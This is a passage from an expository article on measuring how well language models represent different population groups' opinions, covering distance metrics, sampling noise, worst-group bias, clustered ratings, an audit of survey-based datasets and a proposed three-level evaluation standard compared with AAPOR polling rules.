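In the earlier example, two groups of equal size support option A at 80% and 20%, and the model reverses these figures. The overall distance is 0, but the distance for each group is 0.6. Errors probably cancel partially more often than completely. If the model instead gives 70% for the first group and 40% for the second, its errors are −10 and +20 percentage points, so the average distance within groups is 0.15 and the overall distance is 0.05.

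When the groups make up the whole population, the overall distance cannot exceed the weighted average of the group distances. It equals that average only if the errors are all in the same direction.

### Movement towards a group's real answers

A steered model should end up closer to the group than it started. Wu and Bodhwani measure this as

gain = D(default answers, group's answers) − D(steered answers, group's answers),

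where D is a distance such as total variation. A positive gain means that the instruction helped. A model can change its answers a great deal, and even in the right direction, without any gain.

*Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) compared eight models with 15 surveys from Pew's American Trends Panel. In one survey, 34% of Americans said they worried "a lot" about paying bills, compared with 12% of those earning at least $100,000. Across all the answer options, high earners differed from the public by 0.22. When GPT-4o-mini was told to answer as a high earner, its answers moved in roughly the right direction, but by 0.55. Had they started from the public's true answers, they would have ended up at least 0.33 from those of real high earners, a gain of −0.11 or worse. On worries about jobs, telling the model to answer as a Hispanic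 person didn't change its answers at all, although the real difference was 0.23.

A test of steering should also include questions on which groups hardly differ, because a model that produces a difference there is relying on a stereotype. On average, each gender's answers differed from the public's by 0.039, while GPT-4o-mini's answers shifted by 0.074 when it was given a gender.

A model that passes separate tests on single traits, such as age and religion, may still misrepresent people who combine them, such as older Muslims. Each trait on its own produced a characteristic error in a model's answers. If a model used both traits in a description such as "Black and Republican", its error should resemble the sum of the two single-trait errors. In 75% to 82% of cases, the error was closer to that of one trait alone than to the sum. For GPT-4o-mini, the expected figure was about 40% if the model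 combined traits perfectly and 84% if it always dropped one. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did no better, at 79% and 78%.

### The noise floor

Even a perfect model would not score a distance of zero, because the human figures come from a sample. For a question on which a population splits evenly between two answers, the expected distance between n respondents and their own population is about 0.4/√n. This is 0.056 for 50 respondents and 0.018 for 500, so a model that matched two such groups perfectly would seem about three times further from the one with 50 respondents.

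The floor rises with the number of possible answers. With five equally popular answers, the answer shares in a sample of 50 respondents are about 0.11 from the population's on average. *On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution* (2012) proves a general upper bound on this average distance, which in terms of total variation is ½ · √(k/n) for k answers and n respondents. The bound is useful when the true shares are unknown.

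Noise from small samples can produce false findings about minorities. In Rennard and Xypolopoulos's raw results, models seemed worst at representing rare combinations such as Republican atheists. The raw distance for that group was 0.277, and the researchers attributed 0.099 of it to the small number of real respondents. After they corrected for noise, models did no worse on rare combinations than on common ones.

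Estimating the model's answer frequencies by sampling also adds noise. On an evenly split question, 20 sampled answers give an expected error of about 0.09, a larger error than 50 human respondents give. This noise is easy to reduce because more samples from a model are cheap.

Researchers can estimate the noise in the human data with a split-half test. They divide a group's respondents at random into two halves, score one half against the other as if it were a model, and average over many such divisions. For the Pew data, the average distance between halves was 0.079 for groups defined by one trait, 0.120 for two traits and 0.147 for three. GPT-4o-mini's distances from the real groups were well above this noise, at 0.212, 0.238 and 0.269.

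The split-half distance is about twice what a perfect model would score against the whole sample, because each half has only half as many people and both halves contain noise. For groups defined by one trait, a perfect model would therefore score about 0.04.

For scores where higher is better, the same procedure gives a ceiling. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of simulated survey respondents, held-out people scored only about 0.83 when compared with the other participants. A model that scored 0.80 would be close to that ceiling, although the ceiling is a rough estimate because only 53 people were held out.

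### Finding the worst-served group

Reporting more groups also raises the chance that at least one interval misses the true value. With a 95% interval for each of 20 independent groups, that chance is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

The lowest group's score is especially misleading because researchers pick it for being low. Suppose a model satisfies 70% of people in each of 20 groups, and the test has 50 people per group. Chance alone will bring the lowest group's score down to about 58% on average. With five groups, it would be about 62%. Dividing people into more groups therefore makes a model look less fair even if the model hasn't changed.

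Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same upward bias in every common measure of differences between groups, including the gap between the best and worst. They recommend the variance of the group scores, which researchers can correct by subtracting the average sampling variance:

true variance between groups ≈ observed variance − average squared standard error.

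If 20 groups of 50 people have scores with a standard deviation of 9 points, and each score has a standard error of 6.5, the corrected variance is 81 − 42 = 39, which gives a true standard deviation of about 6 points.

Ordinary resampling does not fix this bias, because each resample adds more noise. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups that a model served equally well, so the true variance between groups was zero. In 1,000 repetitions, the usual 95% intervals never included zero, while intervals that also corrected for the noise from resampling included it 99.7% of the time. In a dataset on income, a model seemed to identify high earners better in some race and age groups than in others, but these differences were no longer statistically significant after the correction.

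Researchers who need to name the worst group have three options. They can widen the intervals, which for 20 groups means using 3.0 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. They can pool information across groups, as multilevel regression does. With the figures above, pooling would move a group's score from 58% to about 64% if the average were 70%, which could hide a real failure. They can also use half of the respondents to identify the lowest-scoring group and the other half to measure its score. The score from the second half is free of the selection effect but less precise, because the sample is smaller.

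### Many ratings from each person

A test with 1,000 people who each give 20 ratings has 20,000 ratings, but they are not 20,000 independent pieces of evidence. If ρ is the correlation between two ratings by the same person and m is the number of ratings per person, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1) · ρ.

With m = 20 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so the 20,000 ratings give only as much information as about 6,900 independent ones. Ignoring this would make the reported margins of error about 40% too narrow.

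The correlation varies widely between tasks. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, differences in strictness between raters accounted for 27% to 33% of the variance in ratings. With a correlation of 0.3, the 20,000 ratings would give only as much information as about 3,000 independent ratings. In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (2025), where three raters graded code against a fixed rubric, differences between raters accounted for almost none of the variance. Judgments about values seem closer to the language-teaching case, but a pilot can measure the correlation.

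When each person rates both models in a comparison, subtracting one rating from the other removes the person's strictness but not their lasting preference for one model's style. Researchers who plan to report differences should therefore calculate ρ from those differences.

### Resampling people and prompts

Bootstrapping by person is a simple way to get a margin of error that allows for this clustering. Researchers draw people at random with replacement until the new sample has as many people as the original. They keep all of each person's ratings, and someone drawn twice counts twice. They then recalculate the weights and the score, and repeat the whole process about 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the scores forms the interval.

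Resampling by prompt works the same way but accounts for chance in the choice of prompts. If a model's coverage varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.25, a test with 60 prompts has a margin of error of about 6 points, however many people take part. Resampling people is enough to support a claim about how a model handles those 60 prompts, but a claim about moral questions in general requires resampling both. Researchers can do this by drawing people and prompts independently and keeping the ratings where both were drawn. The resulting intervals tend to be slightly too wide, which is safer than being too narrow. OvertonBench's intervals account for the choice of questions but not for the choice of the 60 or so people who answered each one.

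Researchers comparing two models should calculate the difference in their scores within each resample. Difficult prompts affect both models, so the difference is often much more precise than either score. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) also recommends paired comparisons. It notes that when several questions concern the same scenario, standard errors corrected for clustering did better than the bootstrap in simulations.

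Some uncertainty comes from the model, which may answer differently when asked again or when the prompt is worded differently. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluations, cites evidence that standard errors can more than triple once researchers allow for repeated sampling of the same items. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, resamples its 225 scenarios, but its intervals don't account for changes in prompt wording. Running a test with several paraphrases of its prompts would show whether wording affects the scores more than the choice of model does.

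### Average, equal-group and worst-group scores

Even when a report gives every group's score, readers may still need one number to choose a model. Suppose three groups make up 70%, 20% and 10% of the population, and the table shows the percentage of each group that gets the kind of reply it wants.

| | Group A (70%) | Group B (20%) | Group C (10%) | Population average | Equal-group average | Worst group |
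|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 85 | 55 | 40 | **74.5** | 60.0 | 40 |
| Model Y | 75 | 80 | 45 | 73.0 | **66.7** | 45 |
| Model Z | 65 | 60 | 60 | 63.5 | 61.7 | **60** |

Each rule picks a different model. The two averages use the prevalence weights and equal weights discussed earlier. The worst-group score suits a developer who has promised a minimum standard for everyone, but it depends on the least reliable figure in the table. If the test has 50 people from group C, model Z's 60% has a margin of error of about 14 points.

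An index of evenness can also mislead by favoring a less accurate model. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine open models reproduced answers to the World Values Survey in 59 countries. It defined accuracy as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and measured evenness by dividing the standard deviation of the countries' scores by their mean, so lower values are more even. GLM-4-9B was the most accurate, with a mean score of 0.74 and a standard deviation equal to 4.9% of that mean. ChatGLM3-6B was the most even, at 2.9%, and also ranked first on an index combining accuracy and evenness.

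However, ChatGLM3-6B's combined score implies an average accuracy of only about 0.68. A country two standard deviations below the average would score about 0.67 with GLM-4-9B and 0.64 with ChatGLM3-6B. GLM-4-9B, though less even across countries, would therefore probably serve badly represented countries better too. Jian and colleagues recognise that a uniformly poor model can look equal, and they report accuracy alongside evenness. A developer who cares about the worst-served countries should look at those countries' scores directly.

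### A closer match that people liked less

All of these scores treat human answers as the target. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people prefer a model that comes closer to that target. The researchers sorted replies to requests for advice on Reddit into five types. The two constructive types were support and honest challenge. Their failed versions were, respectively, comfort that lets people avoid the problem, and cynicism. The fifth type was neutral, practical help. Between 91% and nearly 100% of replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were supportive, compared with 46% of highly rated human replies.

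The researchers then used three methods to train a smaller model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, to imitate human replies. They measured variety by the effective number of types, which is 1 if a model always uses one type and 5 if it uses all five equally. By this measure, training raised the model's variety from 2.3 to between 4.1 and 4.4, which matches or exceeds the 4.1 for people.

People disagreed. In a blind study, 178 participants with experience of giving advice ranked replies by what the person asking would want to hear. They placed each imitation model above the original in only 23% to 25% of rankings. The results were almost the same when they ranked replies by which would help more in the longer term. The imitation models had learned to challenge people, but often in the wrong way. Where the human reply offered an honest challenge, 57% to 68% of the models' replies were cynical. The participants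 were judging advice to strangers, and popular Reddit replies are not a random sample of human advice, but the result is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

A second repair used human replies only to guide the choice of approach, let the model write the advice, and then trained it further on quality ratings. A new group of 159 participants ranked this model above the original 49.5% of the time for immediate preference and 56.3% for longer-term help, though they rated its advice slightly more harmful. Matching what people say and giving them replies they prefer are therefore different goals. A developer who claims both needs to measure how far the model's answers are from human answers and also have people rate the finished model's replies.

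## A standard for new evaluations, applied to existing ones

Showing that an algorithm can tell two kinds of user apart takes much less evidence than showing that a chatbot reflects American opinion. It is often unclear which kind of claim a published work makes. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related topics that were public by mid-October 2026. Only 29 specified both a kind of pluralism and an empirical human reference, meaning actual people whose judgments define success.

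Some of the other 41 works concern individual users or abstract values and have no population to name, so their exclusion doesn't necessarily indicate a flaw. A single coder classified all 70, and a second might have decided some cases differently. The count is generous in one respect, because a work can qualify without sampling its reference group well. The 29 include *PLURAL*, even though language models wrote its comparisons. PRISM has 1,500 real raters but isn't included because it doesn't test a model against any particular population. Only four of the 29 concern Overton pluralism, and none of those four measures coverage separately for different countries or subgroups.

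### Three levels of claim

The standard below is a proposal, which no professional body has adopted. It sets minimum requirements for three claims of increasing strength.

| | Level 1: the method can recover differing preferences | Level 2: the model serves these groups | Level 3: the model matches this population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Simulated users, each with a published rule | Named groups in a named country and year | A defined population, with a note of whom the sample misses |
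| Recruitment | None | Real people, with quotas on age, sex, education and traits tied to the values at issue | A probability sample, or a Level 2 sample that passes benchmark checks |
| Prompts | Some on which users agree and some on which they disagree | Natural and contested sets, reported separately | As Level 2, or the questions of an existing survey |
| Candidate sets | A known right answer for each user | A reply that each group accepted in a pilot, and a way to reject all replies | As Level 2, or the survey's own answer options |
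| Weights | Results for equal and unequal group sizes | Weights within each group, with each person counted once | Weights to the whole population, with a source for every target |
| Uncertainty | Variation between repeated runs | An effective sample of at least 196 per group, and intervals for groups and gaps | As Level 2, plus the noise floor |
| Disclosure | The share of disputed pairs, and the best score possible without knowing the user | Supplier, dates, pay, exclusions, group sizes and design effects | As Level 2, plus response rates and benchmark results |

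Synthetic splits are enough for Level 1 because the claim is only about the method. The Level 2 minimum, an effective sample of 196, gives a 7-point margin of error for one group. Comparing two groups with the same margin requires twice as many people in each.

For the benchmark check at Level 3, researchers add several questions that a recent, high-quality probability survey has already asked. These should be close to the topic of the test and must not be used for weighting. A test of replies about grief might include a question about how often people pray. If the developer claims accuracy to within 5 points and the sample misses the benchmarks by an average of 8, the sample fails. With the same 5-point limit, most of the opt-in samples in Pew's 2021 comparison would fail too. Passing is only indirect evidence of accuracy, because a sample can match the benchmark on prayer and still misrepresent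 people's views of chatbot replies.

### Comparison with the rules for polls

Pollsters have argued about opt-in samples for much longer than AI researchers have. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) set up a task force on the subject in 2008. Its *AAPOR Report on Online Panels* (Baker, Blumberg and colleagues, 2010) concluded that researchers should avoid opt-in panels when they want accurate estimates for a population, but accepted them for some other purposes, where the lower cost may justify them. One member of the task force disagreed with the conclusions and had his name taken off the report.

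Level 3 mostly follows that advice, though the benchmark route is a concession. Level 2 is more lenient, because "the model serves religious Americans" is still a statement about a population. To fix this, the claim should name the pool, as in "religious American adults recruited through Prolific". Researchers should also avoid calling the sample representative, which the task force's report, as quoted by Langer, advises against.

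Level 2 also requires intervals, which the task force's report called misleading for opt-in samples. Since 2015, however, AAPOR has let researchers report precision for such samples if they describe the statistical model behind the figure, how they checked its assumptions and how they did the calculation (AAPOR, 2016). AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) keeps this rule. A Level 2 report should therefore state its main assumption, usually that panel members answer as other people of the same age, education and religion would, and give whatever evidence supports it.

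The 2026 code also covers simulated respondents. It does not count AI-generated responses as participants, and it reserves words such as "poll" and "survey" for data that come mainly from people. The proposed standard likewise keeps a test that relies on simulated respondents at Level 1, however many it uses.

The code mainly regulates disclosure and leaves advice on good design to other documents, so a pollster can largely comply by honestly describing a poor sample. AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) lists twelve items, including the sponsor, exact wording, recruitment, payment, dates, weighting and data checks. The proposed standard adopts nearly all of them but is stricter about subgroup sizes, which AAPOR lets researchers supply within 30 days of a request. A test of pluralism should report these sizes next to the scores, because a score from 20 people is much less reliable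 than one from 400.

News organisations can be stricter still. ABC News rejects samples that are entirely opt-in, though it may accept a probability sample that includes some opt-in respondents if the pollster calibrates the two properly. Enns and Marshall (2026), however, argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that random sampling no longer reliably indicates accuracy. They work for Verasight, a survey firm that uses both methods, so they have an interest in the question. But their argument has some merit because so few people answer some polls, and pollsters who use probability samples should report benchmark results too.

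AAPOR's rules were written for surveys of people, so they say little about how to question the model under test. Wu and Bodhwani fill this gap with a minimum report for every result:

- the kind of pluralism claimed
- the human reference and sampling frame
- how the researchers collected judgments and candidate replies
- how they obtained the model's answers
- the measure that tests the claim
- for claims about subgroups, the number of people in each and the uncertainty, alongside the overall score.

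The fourth item is easy to overlook. Researchers can read the probability that a model gives each option, sample its answers many times, or ask it to estimate the percentages, and these methods can give different results. The proposed standard includes the whole list and sets the minimum evidence needed for each claim. For Levels 2 and 3, it also requires researchers to say in advance what result would count as failure.

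### Three resources built from surveys

Some of the best human data for these tests comes from surveys that had nothing to do with AI. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, which uses 1,498 questions from 15 Pew polls conducted from 2017 to 2021 to compare a model's answers with those of Americans overall and of 60 demographic groups. The researchers kept Pew's survey weights, so the human figures estimate the opinions of the public and not just of the people who replied. They sensibly describe the dataset as a way to probe models, not a benchmark to optimise, since a model trained to match these answers would reproduce opinions that are now at least five years old.

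Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, took a similar approach across countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model and found its answers most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages.

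Naming a country in the prompt made the model's answers more similar to that country's overall, but there were still large errors on some questions. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer 0.8% of the time by default, about 30 points too low, and 73.9% of the time when asked how a Russian would respond, about 43 points too high.

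GlobalOpinionQA's published formula divides the number of respondents in a country who chose an answer by the number who answered the question, without using survey weights. If a survey deliberately included extra people from one region, the formula would give that region too much influence. Anyone reusing the dataset for a claim about a country should apply the weights from the original surveys. AAPOR requires researchers to say explicitly when they have not weighted their data, and its *Call for Comments* on the draft code explains that readers should not have to infer such things.

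*PLURAL* is a step further removed from the original answers. It starts from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey and the European Values Study and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. The released version uses 100 people from each of 20 countries. The researchers used survey weights to work out each country's mix of sex, age and education, then drew people to match it. Even a perfectly random sample of 100 people would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points for a national share.

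A language model read each person's survey answers and wrote a request for advice, a reply the person should prefer and a reply they should reject. This produced roughly 500,000 comparisons, which none of the 2,000 survey respondents saw. The comparisons preserve considerable information about values. A simple classifier could identify which of five countries a person came from 78% of the time using the comparisons, compared with 89% using the survey answers and 20% by chance. But models trained on the comparisons for different countries were much alike and kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' real value profiles.

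The researchers then had 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan compare replies from models trained on *PLURAL* with replies from other models. Evaluators judged which reply was more typical of values in their country, rather than which they preferred. They chose the trained model over the untrained original 66% of the time, though the 58% in Brazil was not significantly better than chance. About three-quarters of the evaluators were men, and more than half were under 30. The results show that training moved the model towards this group's idea of national values, which may be a stereotype.

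### An audit of six resources

The last column below gives the strongest claim that each resource can support.

| Resource | Whose judgments | Survey weights | Main gap | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 Prolific members, nearly half in the UK and US samples | No; quotas in the UK and US only | People chose their own topics, and most national samples are tiny | Level 1; Level 2 for a few large UK and US groups, after weighting and adjustment for topic |
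| Community Alignment | 3,603 hired raters in five countries | No; a balanced subset | Not balanced on education or politics | Level 1, with candidate sets worth reusing |
| OvertonBench | 1,208 Americans on Prolific | No; quotas that include party | About 60 people per question | Level 1, and close to Level 2 for the sample as a whole |
| OpinionQA | Respondents to 15 Pew polls | Yes | No chatbot replies; answers from 2017 to 2021 | Level 3 for survey opinions, with intervals added |
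| GlobalOpinionQA | Respondents to two international survey programmes | Not in the published formula | No chatbot replies | Level 3 for survey opinions where the national sample qualifies, with weights and intervals added |
| *PLURAL* | Models' guesses based on 2,000 people's survey answers | Only to select the 2,000 | Nobody checked the comparisons with the people they represent | Level 1 |

The two resources that can reach Level 3 contain no chatbot replies, and the three in which people judged chatbot replies fall short on sampling. None of the six would support a company's claim that its chatbot gives Indian adults the replies they want.

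### A planned evaluation, from claim to table

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its assistant serves religious and non-religious American adults equally well when a message gives no hint of the user's faith. This is a Level 2 claim.

**People.** The developer recruits 500 people who identify with a religion and 500 who are atheist, agnostic or nothing in particular, all from one opt-in panel. Each group has quotas for age, sex, education and party. The religious group also has a quota for how important religion is to its members, since those who join online panels may be less devout than other believers. Pew's reference survey and the World Values Survey can supply the targets for quotas and weights.

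**Prompts and replies.** The study uses 30 natural prompts, drawn at random from real conversations, and 30 contested ones on subjects such as grief, marriage and raising children. Each person sees ten of each kind, plus two repeats. Every prompt comes with the assistant's reply and three alternatives (one religious, one secular and one balanced) in random order. A pilot with 200 people checks that each group finds at least one reply acceptable. In the main study, people mark each reply as acceptable or not, then choose a favourite or decline to.

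**Score.** The main score is the share of the assistant's replies that a group finds acceptable, and the test is on the gap between the two groups' scores. The developer also reports how often people reject the assistant's reply but accept an alternative, because in those cases a better reply was available.

**Precision.** Assume that one person's ratings have a correlation of 0.3 and that acceptance is near 50%, the least favourable case. The variance of a person's average over ten ratings is then 0.25 × (1 + 9 × 0.3)/10 = 0.0925. If weighting has a design effect of 1.3, each group has an effective size of 385. If the gap also varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 10 points, its standard error for each set of 30 prompts is

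√(2 × 0.0925/385 + 0.10²/30) = 0.0285,

which gives a margin of error of about 5.6 points.

**Failure.** The claim fails if, for either set of prompts, the 95% interval for the gap extends beyond 10 points in either direction. An inconclusive result therefore counts as failure, because the developer making the claim has the burden of proof. If there were no real gap, each set would meet this condition about 88% of the time. The 10-point limit is a value judgment, and the developer should publish it before collecting any data. The claim also fails if either group finds fewer than 70% of the replies acceptable, since an assistant could serve both groups equally badly.

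The published table might look like this, with invented results:

| Prompts | Religious (500 people, effective size 385) | Non-religious (500 people, effective size 385) | Gap and 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 86% ± 3 | 88% ± 3 | −2 (−8 to +4) | Pass |
| Contested | 71% ± 3 | 83% ± 3 | −12 (−18 to −6) | Fail |

The margins of error for each group account for chance in who took part, and the intervals for the gap also account for the choice of prompts. With these results, the developer could not claim to serve both groups equally well. It could say that the gap on everyday requests was within 10 points if it also reported the failure on contested requests.

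An approximate budget, using PRISM-X's rate of £12 an hour, is:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 1,000 people for 45 minutes | £9,000 |
| Panel fee, assumed to be a third of pay | £3,000 |
| Pilot with 200 people | £2,400 |
| Replacements for 10% of participants | £1,200 |
| 60 hours of editing the alternative replies, at £25 an hour | £1,500 |
| **Total** | **£17,100** |

To work towards Level 3, the developer could put five of the contested prompts to about 1,000 members of a randomly recruited panel. If a quarter of those members were non-religious, the margin of error for the gap on the five prompts would be about 5.4 points under the same assumptions. The budget above does not include this step, which would need a price quote from the panel.

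### Whether academic groups can afford it

Teams outside large companies can also meet Levels 1 and 2 of this standard. Level 1 uses simulated users, which cost very little. Level 2 is within reach of a funded academic project, since the planned evaluation costs only slightly more than PRISM's researchers spent on recruitment. Teams with less money can test fewer prompts, compare two large groups of people instead of five small ones, or share a sample by having the same people rate several teams' models.

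Disclosure takes even less work. *Template for the AAPOR Appendix A* (2026) is a form on which authors enter AAPOR's required items for each data source, and every article must include it. An AI conference could ask for something similar.

The objection is stronger for Level 3. Probability samples are expensive, many countries have no randomly recruited online panel, and existing surveys contain no chatbot replies. Even Level 2 can be impossible to meet for some populations. *PLURAL* ran no human evaluation in Malaysia or Zimbabwe because it could not find enough evaluators there on Prolific. A strict standard could discourage work on the people whom AI research already neglects.

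Relaxing the standard for those countries would not help their people much, because a company could then claim to reflect Zimbabwean values without having asked any Zimbabweans. It would be better if developers that sell products there paid for the samples, and if journals accepted Level 1 work on those countries under a modest title. A paper called "A method for learning national values, tested on simulated Zimbabwean users" would be accurately titled and still worth publishing.
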